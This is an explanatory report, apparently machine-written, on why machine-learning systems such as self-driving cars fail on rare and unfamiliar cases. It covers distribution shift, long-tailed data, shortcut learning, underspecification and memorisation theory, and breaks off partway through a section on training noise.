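# Why machine-learning systems fail on rare and unfamiliar cases, and whether the lessons of self-driving cars apply to other fields

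## Rare cases, changed conditions and self-driving cars: the background

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. A training procedure can use a large collection of labelled pictures to derive rules for telling a cyclist from a mailbox, so nobody has to write those rules by hand. Such software now drives taxis, reads medical scans, forecasts the weather and predicts how molecules behave. It tends to work well on cases that resemble its examples, but it often works badly on cases that were rare among them or that come from conditions they never covered. Self-driving cars have shown this weakness in public for years, and people in other fields now look to driving for ways to deal with it.

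### What a model learns, and what a test measures

Most of these systems rely on supervised learning. Each training example pairs an input x, such as a camera image, with the correct answer y, such as "pedestrian". The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers. The training procedure runs the model on some examples, scores the errors, changes the numbers slightly to reduce the errors, and repeats this many times. The trained model estimates P(y | x), the probability of each answer given the input.

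The training examples come from particular cities, hospitals, seasons and cameras. The *training distribution* is the mix of cases they were drawn from, including how often each kind occurs. If nine in ten images show dry roads, that proportion is part of the training distribution.

Developers check a model on examples that they kept out of training. In the usual arrangement, described in *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020), they use a training set to fix the model's adjustable numbers and a validation set to watch for memorisation during development, and they leave a test set untouched until the end. Because all three sets come from the same source, the test score is a fair estimate of how the model will do on further cases from that source, but not from any other. Applying the score to a new hospital or city requires assuming that the new cases follow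 the old mix. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call this the closed-world assumption. Castro and colleagues point out that this assumption often fails in medical imaging.

A held-out test can also miss a serious fault even when the data source stays the same. Suppose one image in 10,000 shows an overturned lorry and the model gets every such image wrong. These errors lower its accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, and a test set of 10,000 images will contain, on average, one such image.

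### Three kinds of change

A case is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it comes from a different mix of cases than the training data. *Distribution shift* is the difference between the mix in the training data and the mix a system encounters in use. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, sorts shifts into three kinds by which part of the data's statistics changes.

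In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, while the right answer for any given input stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the driving example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. In medicine, a model trained mostly on younger patients may have to read the scans of older ones.

*Label shift* is a change in how common each label is, P(y), while the examples with a given label look the same as before. For instance, a pedestrian detector trained on suburban roads might be used downtown, where pedestrians are far more common. A diagnostic model trained in a specialist clinic where half the patients are ill might be used for general screening, where far fewer people are ill.

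The remaining kind, *concept shift*, changes the relation between input and answer, P(y | x). *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) describes an example in traffic-light control, where the same number of vehicles in each lane can lead to quite different traffic over the next few minutes once driving patterns in the area have changed. In medicine, two hospitals can grade the same image differently because their annotation rules differ. The COVID-19 pandemic also caused concept shift, according to *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*. Models that predicted how many patients a hospital would have became inaccurate when people with mild illness stayed away and more high-risk patients arrived.

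The remedy depends on the kind of shift. Under covariate shift, a well-fitted model can remain valid if its training data covered the new inputs, but nothing guarantees its behaviour on inputs the data left out. Under label shift, an unchanged model can produce a much larger share of false alarms. Suppose a test catches 90% of ill patients and clears 90% of healthy ones. Where half the patients are ill, 90% of its alarms are correct. Where one patient in a hundred is ill, a thousand patients produce 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so only about one alarm in twelve is correct. Developers who know the new frequencies can correct for them by weighting each training example by its answer's new frequency divided by the old one. For concept shift, Castro and colleagues see no clear statistical solution, and someone may have to label the data again.

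In practice, conditions seldom change one at a time. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate-cancer model trained on sharp images from a research scanner, mostly of younger men, and then used with ordinary clinical scanners on an older population, so that both the images and the patients differ from those in training. The model may also have learned to treat image quality as a sign of cancer risk. If so, image quality is a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general.

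### A rare case and a changed world

People often confuse rare cases with cases outside the training distribution. Hodge and colleagues illustrate both with a traffic-sign detector built for European roads. Some European signs are so uncommon that only a few training images contain them, and the detector may fail to learn them. A Chinese sign poses a different problem, because the developers never meant the system to handle it. Hodge and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) broadly enough to cover both. On the narrower definition given above, only the Chinese sign is OOD, because the uncommon European sign belongs to the training distribution.

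In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a system is failing because a case is rare or because conditions have changed. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, describes a system trained on driving data gathered in fair weather. The data contain no people in yellow raincoats, so the system learns to classify anything yellow as a road sign. The example reflects a real problem that his team found in an early perception system, which had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones.

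A pedestrian in a yellow raincoat can be a rare case or a distribution shift, depending on how a company collects its data. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of all pedestrians over a year are out in the rain and that one in fifty of those wears a yellow raincoat, which makes one pedestrian in 500 overall. A company that records 100,000 pedestrians in all weathers will have about 200 in yellow raincoats, and recording more pedestrians will bring in more of them, so the raincoat is a rare case. A company that records only on dry days will have none, even among ten million pedestrians, so the raincoat is a distribution shift caused by the company's own choice of when to record.

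If the first company's dataset had only 500 pedestrians, the chance that it contained no raincoat would be about 37%. In that case, an engineer would find no yellow pedestrians in either dataset, but the first company would need more of the same recording and the second would need a different kind. The engineer could tell the two cases apart only by knowing how the data were gathered. A held-out test on dry-day data would not help, because the test set would have no raincoats either.

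Koopman would call the raincoat an *edge case* on either account. The term usually means a rare or unusual situation that a system may handle badly, and engineers have tended to collect such situations in catalogues. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object that catalogues do not scale and ignore what a model can generalise from its training data. They instead define difficult cases relative to the distribution of those data. Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, similarly defines an edge case as whatever training has insufficiently addressed, however ordinary it looks to a person. Engineers can act on this definition, but Koopman accepts that it makes every mistake by a self-driving car an edge case, equipment defects aside. Saying that edge cases cause the failures is then true by definition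 and does not explain them.

Many edge cases are unusual combinations of familiar objects. When a pedestrian is leaning on the fixed post of a stop sign, a driver should stop and then go. When a construction worker is holding the sign on a loose pole, the driver should stay stopped until the worker turns it round. The sign, the pole and the person are all common in training data, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Thirty yes-or-no features of a street scene allow more than a billion.

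### The long tail

Statisticians say a distribution has a *long tail* when a few kinds of case are common and many others are each rare but together make up a notable share of all cases. A standard model is the Zipf distribution, in which the second most common kind occurs half as often as the most common, the third occurs one-third as often, and so on. The example below uses a Zipf distribution with 1,000 kinds of case and a dataset of 100,000 examples drawn from it.

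| Rank of the kind | Share of all cases | Expected examples in the dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 13.4% | 13,359 |
| 10th | 1.34% | 1,336 |
| 100th | 0.134% | 134 |
| 1,000th | 0.0134% | 13 |

The ten most common kinds make up 39% of all cases. The 900 kinds ranked below the hundredth make up 31%, though none appears more than about once in 750 cases. If a model needed 100 examples of a kind to handle it properly (an arbitrary threshold), it would handle the 133 most common kinds and mishandle the rest, which make up 27% of cases.

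A million examples would fix this for a list of 1,000 kinds, because even the rarest kind would then appear about 134 times. But if the list had a million kinds, the same million examples would provide at least a hundred each of only the 694 most common kinds, which make up about half of all cases. For rare events, *data scarcity* means having too few useful examples of the cases one cares about, however large the whole dataset is.

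Koopman (2018) illustrated the problem with a car that meets one unsafe surprise per million miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each turns up every 100 million miles, so a billion miles of testing will show every kind about ten times, and engineers can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each turns up every 100 billion miles. The same billion miles of testing will then show only about 1% of the kinds, and fixing all of those lengthens the gap between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. The car starts with the same rate of surprises in both cases. The figures are illustrative and don't show which case is closer to real roads.

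Measurements of how rare unusual driving situations are depend heavily on the definition used. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs at Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, for situations such as complex construction zones, animals or furniture on the road, and vehicles cutting in. Their automatic search selected 6,888 miles, about 0.1% of the total. Human reviewers then rejected about 70% of those, leaving roughly 2,000 miles, or 0.03%. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) uses a far looser definition. It ranks situations by frequency in an established public dataset and counts anything outside the most common 80% as long-tail, or rare. Night driving is therefore long-tail, because 88% of the scenes were recorded by day.

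Driving at night and encountering a sofa on the motorway are different kinds of problem. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng criticise engineers for using the phrase "long tail" without a formal definition, and argue that the shape of the distribution is irrelevant. They say the problem is hard because dangerous events are very rare within an enormous variety of situations, so most of the data contain almost no information about them. They add that a safer car produces fewer dangerous events to learn from.

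### What a self-driving system does

A self-driving car carries cameras and usually other sensors, such as lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The traditional design divides the work into stages. *Perception* uses the raw sensor data to identify and locate what is around the car, such as a van, a cyclist or a red light. *Prediction* estimates where each road user will be over the next few seconds. *Planning* chooses a path and a speed based on those estimates, and low-level controllers steer, brake and accelerate to carry out the plan.

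An error early in this chain spreads to the later stages. If the perception stage labels the pedestrian in the raincoat as a sign, the prediction stage treats the pedestrian as stationary, and the planning stage leaves no room for a step into the road. Liu and Feng note that a mistake that may be harmless in a single video frame can lead to a crash if it persists over a run of frames. A small error in predicting a jaywalker's path can cause either needless braking or a collision.

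Many recent systems replace the stages with one *end-to-end* model that maps sensor data directly to driving actions. According to Xu and colleagues, such a model is easier to scale and needs less human labelling of intermediate steps, but separate stages are easier to interpret and debug. When a system with separate stages fails on a rare case, an engineer can often find out whether the car failed to detect a pedestrian or detected the pedestrian but made a wrong prediction.

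### Why driving is the best documented case

Robotaxis now drive so much that some of them encounter events a single driver would never see in a lifetime. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles autonomously, according to the title of the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Stumpf, citing Semafor, reports in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that the fleet had reached roughly 4,000 cars by October 2026. State regulators also publish ride counts, and Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September alone.

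The cars also record their sensor data, so engineers can review the moments before a failure. Companies have released some of these recordings. The dataset that Xu and colleagues published contains 4,021 short driving segments, chosen because they show rare situations, with video from eight cameras around the car.

Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required named companies to report certain crashes in which an automated system was active within 30 seconds of the impact. They must report the most serious within five days. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates about 5,425 reportable crashes a year for automated driving systems, excluding driver-assistance features. Anyone can download the reports, which NHTSA updates monthly with some details removed.

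These reports show what kinds of thing go wrong but are a poor guide to how often. NHTSA warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that companies do not have to state how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so a high count may only reflect a large fleet. Companies also do not have to report near misses, so the public data leaves out cases where a robotaxi misreads a pedestrian but happens not to hit them.

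Even so, few other uses of machine learning have left as full a record, and people draw large conclusions from it. How far those conclusions hold depends on the answers to three questions. The first is why systems with so much training data keep failing on rare and unfamiliar cases. The second is whether rare events account for most of the danger, or whether ordinary mistakes in ordinary conditions matter as much. The third is whether the data curation methods that driving companies have built bring a measured benefit in medicine, weather forecasting, chemistry, robotics and language. Data curation means deliberately choosing, weighting, labelling or generating training examples. Driving companies often do this within a "data engine", a process that repeatedly finds failures and retrains the system on similar cases.

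## Theory: how a model can fit its data and learn the wrong rule

A held-out test measures how well a model works only in the place where the test data came from, so a developer who wants to trust the model in a new city or hospital needs to know something about how the two places differ. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) shows what information would be enough to set an upper limit on the model's error in the new place.

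### A limit on the error in new conditions

Call the setting that supplied the training data S and the new setting T. Let h be a trained rule that gives yes-or-no answers, such as "pedestrian" or "not a pedestrian". Then:

error of h in T ≤ error of h in S + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The first term on the right is the ordinary error, which a held-out test estimates. The second term, ½ d, measures the distance between the settings. Two rules may disagree more often in one setting than in the other, and ½ d is the largest such difference among all pairs of rules that this type of model could represent. The third term, λ, is the lowest total error, in S plus T, that any single one of these rules can achieve.

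The proof has three steps, which a numerical example can show. Suppose h is wrong on 3% of cases in S, the best joint rule is wrong on 2% in S and 4% in T, and ½ d is 10%. In S, the two rules can disagree on at most 5% of cases, because at least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. In T, they can disagree on at most 10 percentage points more, or 15%. The joint rule is wrong on 4% of cases in T, so h is wrong on at most 19%, which is the sum of h's 3% error in S, the 10% for ½ d, and the joint rule's combined error of 6%.

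A developer can estimate the distance in this limit without labelling any images from the new city, usually by training a second model to tell the two cities' images apart. The worse that model does, the smaller the estimated distance. But λ depends on the right answers in T, so the developer has to assume that it is small. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough labelled data to measure λ would not need to carry a model over from S.

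That assumption excludes most concept shift. If two hospitals receive the same mix of images but grade a fifth of them differently, any single rule will be wrong about each of those images at one hospital or the other, so λ is at least 20%, however good the model is.

### Why the limit is usually too loose

The distance term covers every pair of rules that the model could represent, including absurd ones. For a detector trained by day and used at night, one possible rule labels every daytime image "pedestrian" and every night image "not a pedestrian". Another labels every image "not a pedestrian". These two rules disagree on all daytime images and on no night images, so ½ d is 100%. The formula's upper limit on the error at night is then above 100%, which is uninformative. This happens with any network flexible enough to tell day from night, even if it detects pedestrians well in the dark.

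*Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) describes a later version that tightens the limit by requiring one rule in the pair to be the trained one. With a flexible network, this limit can also be too loose to be useful, because the trained rule can be paired with one that gives the same answers by day and the opposite answers by night.

Ben-David and colleagues did not expect their error bound to give usable numbers. They trained models to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews of books, DVDs and other products, then used them to classify reviews of clothing. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance from clothing reviews, which is only one term in the bound, was already well above one half, the error rate of a coin toss. The ordering of the products was more informative, since models trained on products more distant from clothing had higher errors.

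Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, listed 25 limits of this general kind and found that none of the papers proposing them had computed a value for the whole expression. They then computed four of the limits for neural networks, on a digit-recognition task and a chest X-ray task that they had built to satisfy the usual assumptions, and all four came out above 100%.

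Using part of the training data to set a reference point lowered some of the bounds enough to make them informative. The tightest bound still needed labels from the new setting. The best bound that didn't need those labels weights each training example by how much more common its kind is in T than in S. In these two tasks, no kind was more than about 11 times as common in T as in S. The company that records pedestrians only on dry days has no yellow raincoats in its training data, so the ratio for them is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

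### Shortcuts

The inequality does not specify which rule a model will learn. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy example to show how a model can learn the wrong rule and still pass ordinary tests. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers moved the shapes, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify them by position rather than shape.

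At least three rules fit those training pictures: one based on shape, one on location, and one on the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. A held-out test from the same source cannot show which rule the model learned. Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" for both the rule and the cue it relies on. Their real examples include a network that recognises cows on grass but not on a beach, and an X-ray model that had learned to recognise hospitals.

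A million more pictures from the same source would not have helped, because the stars and moons would still have been in the usual corners. Geirhos and colleagues note that large real datasets also still contain systematic biases after growing by orders of magnitude. A different type of network would have helped in the toy example. A convolutional network cannot take the location shortcut because it applies the same small filters everywhere in an image. That design builds in an engineer's assumption that location is irrelevant, which is information the data did not provide.

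A preference for simple rules can make this problem worse. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a learner that returns the shortest rule consistent with its n training examples. If that rule takes k bits to write down, then with probability at least 1 − δ, its error on further cases from the same source is at most (0.69k + ln(1/δ))/n. With 100,000 examples and a δ of 5%, this limit is about 0.7% for a true rule of 1,000 bits and 0.07% for a shortcut of 100 bits. If both fit the examples, the learner returns the shortcut, which also has the lower error limit.

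Yang and colleagues tested this on language models that solve nested calculations step by step. In the training examples, an intermediate result sometimes stayed in the text and happened to equal the final answer, so a model could learn to copy it. Models that read the whole text failed on problems only modestly longer than those in training. Models that saw only the current sub-problem stayed accurate on much longer problems because they could not see the misleading text.

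### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argue that training is often underspecified, meaning that it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data. Similarly, two equations with three unknowns have many solutions and provide no basis for choosing one. Models that score equally well may behave very differently in use, and which one the developer gets depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that set a network's starting point.

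In underspecification, a sound rule scores as well as the faulty ones, so training can produce any of them. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a structural conflict, in which the model with the best test score has to use the shortcut. For example, one skin-cancer model relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they already suspected. The marks helped predict the diagnosis, so ignoring them would have lowered the score, and every well-trained model would share the fault.

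One way to tell these problems apart is to train the same model several times, changing only the random seed, and compare the copies under altered conditions. The copies should all fail in much the same way if test score conflicts with sound behaviour, but differ if the problem is underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues found such differences in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. The repair depends on which problem the developer has. Testing equally scoring copies under altered conditions can identify a sound one if it exists, but if the sound rule scores lower, choosing by test score rejects it.

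Recent experiments show the same variation. In *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, Monin (2026) trained networks on pictures of handwritten digits with an added pixel whose colour gave away the answer, then tested them on pictures without the pixel. In one batch of networks that differed only by random seed, 88 did equally well on both kinds of picture for a while before a lasting gap opened, and 10 never developed a lasting gap during training. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) varied both the training settings and the type of network. Networks with nearly identical accuracy on their original ten classes of object differed markedly when their learned features were reused for other classes. Switching to new classes is a harsher change than moving to a new city, so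 the size of that difference may not carry over to driving.

More data from the same source cannot distinguish between rules that agree on every case the source produces. Even when the source occasionally produces an exception, such as a cow on a beach, models learn slowly from such rare cases.

### One stable cue and one shortcut

*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) uses a model small enough to solve exactly to distinguish three things that people often treat as one: a shortcut that is useful in training, a model that depends on it, and a failure in use. The learner predicts a yes-or-no answer from two yes-or-no cues. The stable cue is equally reliable in every setting, while the shortcut's reliability varies. The learner gives each cue a weight, adds up the weighted votes and answers with the sign of the total, so when the cues disagree,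 the one with the larger weight determines the answer.

Li measures each cue's reliability as twice its accuracy minus one, so a cue that does no better than a coin toss scores 0 and one that is always right scores 1. The stable cue's reliability is γ, and the shortcut's is ρ_train in training and ρ_test in the new setting.

*Attraction* requires only that ρ_train be above zero. A learner that puts no weight on the shortcut can then always reduce its training loss by adding some. The added weight need not cause errors. Li proves that if the stable cue is perfect, a learner with a penalty on large weights always gives the shortcut less weight than the stable cue. The model therefore follows the stable cue whenever the two disagree, and makes no errors in any setting.

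*Switching* happens when the stable cue is imperfect and ρ_train is greater than γ. The shortcut then has the larger weight, so the model gives whatever answer the shortcut indicates. Whether switching happens depends only on the training data.

Whether the model fails depends on the new setting. If it has switched to the shortcut, its error there exceeds that of the stable cue by (γ − ρ_test)/2. The switch reduces error if the shortcut is still more reliable than the stable cue, but the model does worse than a coin toss if ρ_test is below zero.

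Suppose the stable cue is right 90% of the time, and the shortcut is right 95% of the time in training and 40% in the new setting. Then γ is 0.8, ρ_train is 0.9 and ρ_test is −0.2. Because 0.9 is greater than 0.8, the learner switches. Its error on held-out data is 5%, against 10% for the stable cue, so the developer has every reason to prefer it. In the new setting its error is 60%, and the stable cue's is still 10%. The difference of 50 percentage points matches the formula, (0.8 + 0.2)/2. Changing the shortcut's accuracy gives the other outcomes:

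| Shortcut right in training | Shortcut right in new setting | Cue the model follows | Model's error in new setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85% | 40% | Stable cue | 10% |
| 95% | 92% | Shortcut | 8% |
| 95% | 80% | Shortcut | 20% |
| 95% | 40% | Shortcut | 60% |

The learner gives the shortcut weight in the first row but does not switch, while in the second row it switches and benefits. An engineer who discovers that a model depends on a shortcut therefore can't yet tell whether the model will fail.

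More training data of the same kind makes the switch to the shortcut more certain. Li shows that a learner that picks whichever cue made fewer errors on n examples will choose the shortcut with probability at least 1 − exp(−n(ρ_train − γ)²/8). With the numbers above, this probability is at least 63% for 800 examples and over 99.99% for 8,000.

A modest amount of data from the new setting has the opposite effect. In Li's model, the learner's choice of cue depends on the shortcut's average accuracy over all the training data. If examples from the new setting make up more than one-eleventh of the total, that average falls below 90% and the learner goes back to the stable cue.

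Real inputs contain many cues, and their errors are seldom independent, although Li assumes they are. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, keeps that assumption but allows several shortcuts. In one version of the analysis, each cue's influence is the natural logarithm of its odds of being right. A stable cue that is right 90% of the time has an influence of 2.2, and a shortcut that is right 80% of the time has an influence of 1.4. One such shortcut cannot overrule the stable cue, but two together can, because their combined influence is 2.8. A developer who checks shortcuts one at a time would miss this combined effect.

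### Methods that look for the stable cue

*Invariant learning* uses training data from several settings and looks for a relation between input and answer that holds in all of them. Its best-known form is invariant risk minimisation (IRM). *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) describes IRM as seeking a representation of the input for which the same classifier works best in every training setting. This can work only if the shortcut's reliability varies among those settings. If a shortcut is right 98% of the time in one city and 92% in another, the difference reveals that it is unstable, but if it is right 95% of the time in both, nothing in the data distinguishes it from a stable cue. Alavi states the general result that two causal accounts can produce identical training data yet differ on which cue is stable, so choosing between them requires further information.

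A related group of methods, based on the inequality of Ben-David and colleagues, reduces the first two terms by keeping the error in S low while transforming the inputs until data from S and T look alike. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves that every method of this kind faces a lower limit on the third term, λ. A developer can therefore reduce the first two terms and still have a large λ, which cannot be measured without labels.

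*Group reweighting* needs more human input, because someone must divide the training examples into groups, such as cows on grass and cows on beaches. Training then concentrates on the groups with the most errors. Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. It assumes that the groups capture the shortcut and that the training data contain enough examples of each group. Even then, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that a low training loss on a small group does not guarantee accuracy on new examples from that group. A large network can memorise the few beach cows it has seen. Every group's loss then falls to zero, leaving no errors for the method to correct. According to *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), earlier experiments remedied this with strong regularisation,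 which limits how closely the network can fit its training examples.

Comparisons with plain training, which minimises the average loss, give mixed results. When the test setting is entirely new, the special methods have gained little. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* notes that well-tuned plain training beat many of them on image benchmarks in 2021, and that results were similar on a later collection of more realistic shifts. On the PACS benchmark, a model learns from three styles of picture, such as photographs and cartoons, and is tested on a fourth. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reprints older PACS results in which plain training averaged 85.5% accuracy, GroupDRO 84.4% and IRM 83.5%. The best-known alternatives beat plain training by less than one percentage point.

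Group reweighting does much better when the difficult cases are rare in training but present. Alavi compared three such methods with plain training, using the same pretrained network and the same optimiser for all of them. Just Train Twice (JTT) gives extra weight to examples that a first model got wrong, and deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer on balanced data. The figures are accuracies on the worst group:

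| Benchmark and its shortcut | Plain training | GroupDRO | JTT | DFR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 86.3% | 80.6% | 92.2% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 80.5% | 71.2% | 86.9% |
| CelebA (gender, when judging hair colour) | 44.8% | 87.6% | 49.8% | 89.9% |
| Spawrious, simpler version (location) | 55.1% | 80.1% | 53.7% | 71.9% |
| Spawrious, harder version (location) | 34.1% | 40.2% | 26.6% | 44.1% |

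How to compare these methods fairly is debatable. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses group labels to choose the best saved version of every model, including those from plain training. This treats the methods equally, but it helps plain training with information that a developer without group labels would not have. Alavi used the last version of every model, so plain training did not get this help. Part of the advantage in the table therefore comes from the labels themselves.

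The advantage shrinks when the worst groups have almost no training examples. In another of Alavi's experiments, networks had to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four added shortcuts, each of which matched the correct answer 95% of the time. If the shortcuts are independent, all four mislead in about one picture in 160,000, and the training set had only 8,000 pictures. Plain training reached 99.2% accuracy on ordinary test data but 0% on the worst group. GroupDRO reached 34.4% on that group and DFR 43.6%, although about 73% was achievable using the animals alone.

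Removing one shortcut can also make a model more vulnerable to another. Alavi trained networks on photographs of birds in which both the background and a watermark were correlated with the correct label. Training on images with swapped backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. But on pictures where only the watermark was misleading, accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.5%, because the networks had previously relied on the background to override the watermark. Swapping backgrounds also requires good editing tools. With exact tools, Alavi's method reached 93.5% on Waterbirds and 94.1% on UrbanCars, ahead of all three reweighting methods. With edits made by image-generating models, it reached 80.0% and 72.0%, and it brought no improvement on CelebA.

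### How often the conditions hold

Li's model takes the reliability of each cue as given. To apply the same inequality to a pedestrian detector, an engineer would have to think of the shortcut, measure how well it predicts the answer in the training data, and measure it again on labelled data from the place where the car will drive. Developers seldom have all three. Benchmarks can't supply the missing information, because researchers chose or built them to contain strong shortcuts. A 95% match between background and bird is a design decision, so it doesn't show how often a match that strong occurs in a street, a clinic or a laboratory, or how often it later stops holding. Those frequencies have to be measured on real systems.

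## Theory: why rare cases are learned slowly

A model can avoid every shortcut and still do badly on rare cases. Two hundred accurately labelled examples of pedestrians in yellow raincoats may not be enough to learn from, and for rarer cases a company may have only one or two examples. Three theoretical arguments may explain why such cases need so much data. They differ mainly in how many examples of a rare case a model needs, and that number largely determines how fast the model improves as the dataset grows.

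### Learning from a single example

The best image classifiers fit almost all their training labels, including those of bizarre and mislabelled pictures. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that such a close fit, which textbooks usually treat as a fault, is often necessary. In Feldman's model, each class consists of many subtypes, such as birds of one species photographed in flight. The learner is not given the frequency of each subtype in advance, and for many subtypes it cannot determine the label without seeing an example.

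Feldman gives figures for 50,000 subtypes with Zipf frequencies and a training set of 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples, or 8,500, are the only example of their subtype. Some belong to subtypes that make up about one case in 50,000 and are worth learning. Others belong to subtypes up to eleven times rarer, which hardly affect accuracy. The learner cannot tell from a single example which kind it has, so it has to use the average frequency of subtypes seen once, which is 0.47 cases in 50,000.

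That is a tiny share, but 8,500 such subtypes together make up about 8% of future cases. A learner that ignores them and guesses among ten equally common classes will be wrong on nine-tenths of that 8%, which adds about 7 percentage points to its error. Even the best possible learner has an error of about 15%, because another 17% of cases belong to subtypes missing from the training set, and it has to guess those.

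Feldman defines memorisation by comparing a model's performance on an example after training with and without it. If the model labels the example correctly 95% of the time when trained with it and 10% of the time when trained without it, the memorisation score is 0.85. A high score means that the model could not infer the label from the rest of the data. Even if an example is mislabelled, the learner's best policy is to fit its label when it is the only example of its subtype and most labels are right. If the subtype has many other examples, the learner can detect the mistake from them, and memorising it can do harm.

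The argument applies only if the data has a long tail. If few cases belong to subtypes with a frequency near one over the size of the dataset, a model can ignore the single examples and lose almost no accuracy. The argument also requires what Feldman calls coupling, which means that getting one example of a subtype right makes the model more likely to get others of it right.

Some of the evidence for the theory comes from privacy research. Differentially private training limits how much any one example can affect the model, so it also limits memorisation. Feldman cites an experiment on photographs of house numbers in which this kind of training reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 82.7%. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later tested the theory more directly by removing memorised images from standard datasets, and accuracy on new images fell significantly. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022)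 was the first to test the theory on language tasks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, treats the result as support but says it is unclear how far the theory's assumptions apply to more typical datasets.

### The curse of rarity

Feldman's learner can make full use of an example as soon as it has one, but a neural network learns by many small adjustments, and a rare example contributes to very few of them. At each training step, the procedure estimates a *gradient*, the direction in which to change the model's numbers to reduce the error, by averaging over a batch of examples. Liu and Feng ask how noisy this estimate is when only a small fraction p of the examples, the safety-critical ones, contributes anything to it.

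Their theorem assumes that the gradients from normal examples average out to zero and that the squared gradients are about as large for normal examples as for critical ones. The variance of the estimate is then at least 1/p times what it would be if the normal examples' contributions were set to zero. For an event that occurs once in a million examples, that is a factor of a million. The factor is inversely proportional to p, so an event ten times rarer makes it ten times larger. Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential in rarity because they define rarity as the negative logarithm of p.

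Removing normal examples has a greater effect on the amount of data needed. Suppose a fraction p of examples are critical, their average gradient is 1, and the spread of gradients over all examples is also about 1. Over n examples, the average signal is p and the noise is 1/√n, so the signal exceeds the noise only when n is greater than 1/p². Removing the normal examples reduces the noise to √(p/n), so 1/p examples are enough. For a one-in-a-million event, this cuts the requirement from a trillion examples to a million.

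Both conditions are hard to satisfy at once when training something like a pedestrian detector. Gradients from normal examples average zero once the model handles normal cases well, which happens late in training. Liu and Feng expect the second condition to hold mainly at the start, when the model's parameters are still random. By the time the detector handles ordinary pedestrians well, the gradients from those examples have usually shrunk, and so has the noise. The conditions fit Liu and Feng's own application better because they train simulated vehicles to challenge a self-driving car, and ordinary traffic contains almost no information about how to do that.

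Removing the normal examples also requires someone to recognise the critical ones. In a 2022 preprint, Liu and Feng warn against keeping only crashes, because a model also needs the near misses that the car handled correctly. The usual alternative is to give rare classes more weight. According to Liu and Feng, such methods can handle at most about a thousand common examples per rare one, but the ratio in safety-critical perception often exceeds a million.

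### Noise from ordinary driving

In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) give one reason the noise might persist after a model has mastered the common cases. Both work at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. On an ordinary road, a driver often has two equally good options, such as changing lanes or staying put, but a recording shows only the one the driver took. A model that correctly gives each option a probability of 50% still registers an error every time, and training pushes it towards the option the driver chose. These pushes cancel out on average, but they continue throughout training.

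The argument uses a small artificial problem. Nine-tenths of the examples are of one common type, whose label is random, with two equally likely values. The rest belong to many rare types, each with a fixed correct label. A network with one hidden layer learns from these examples by plain *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which adjusts the network after each example or small batch. Let p be the frequency of one rare type, T the number of training steps, and d the number of input dimensions.

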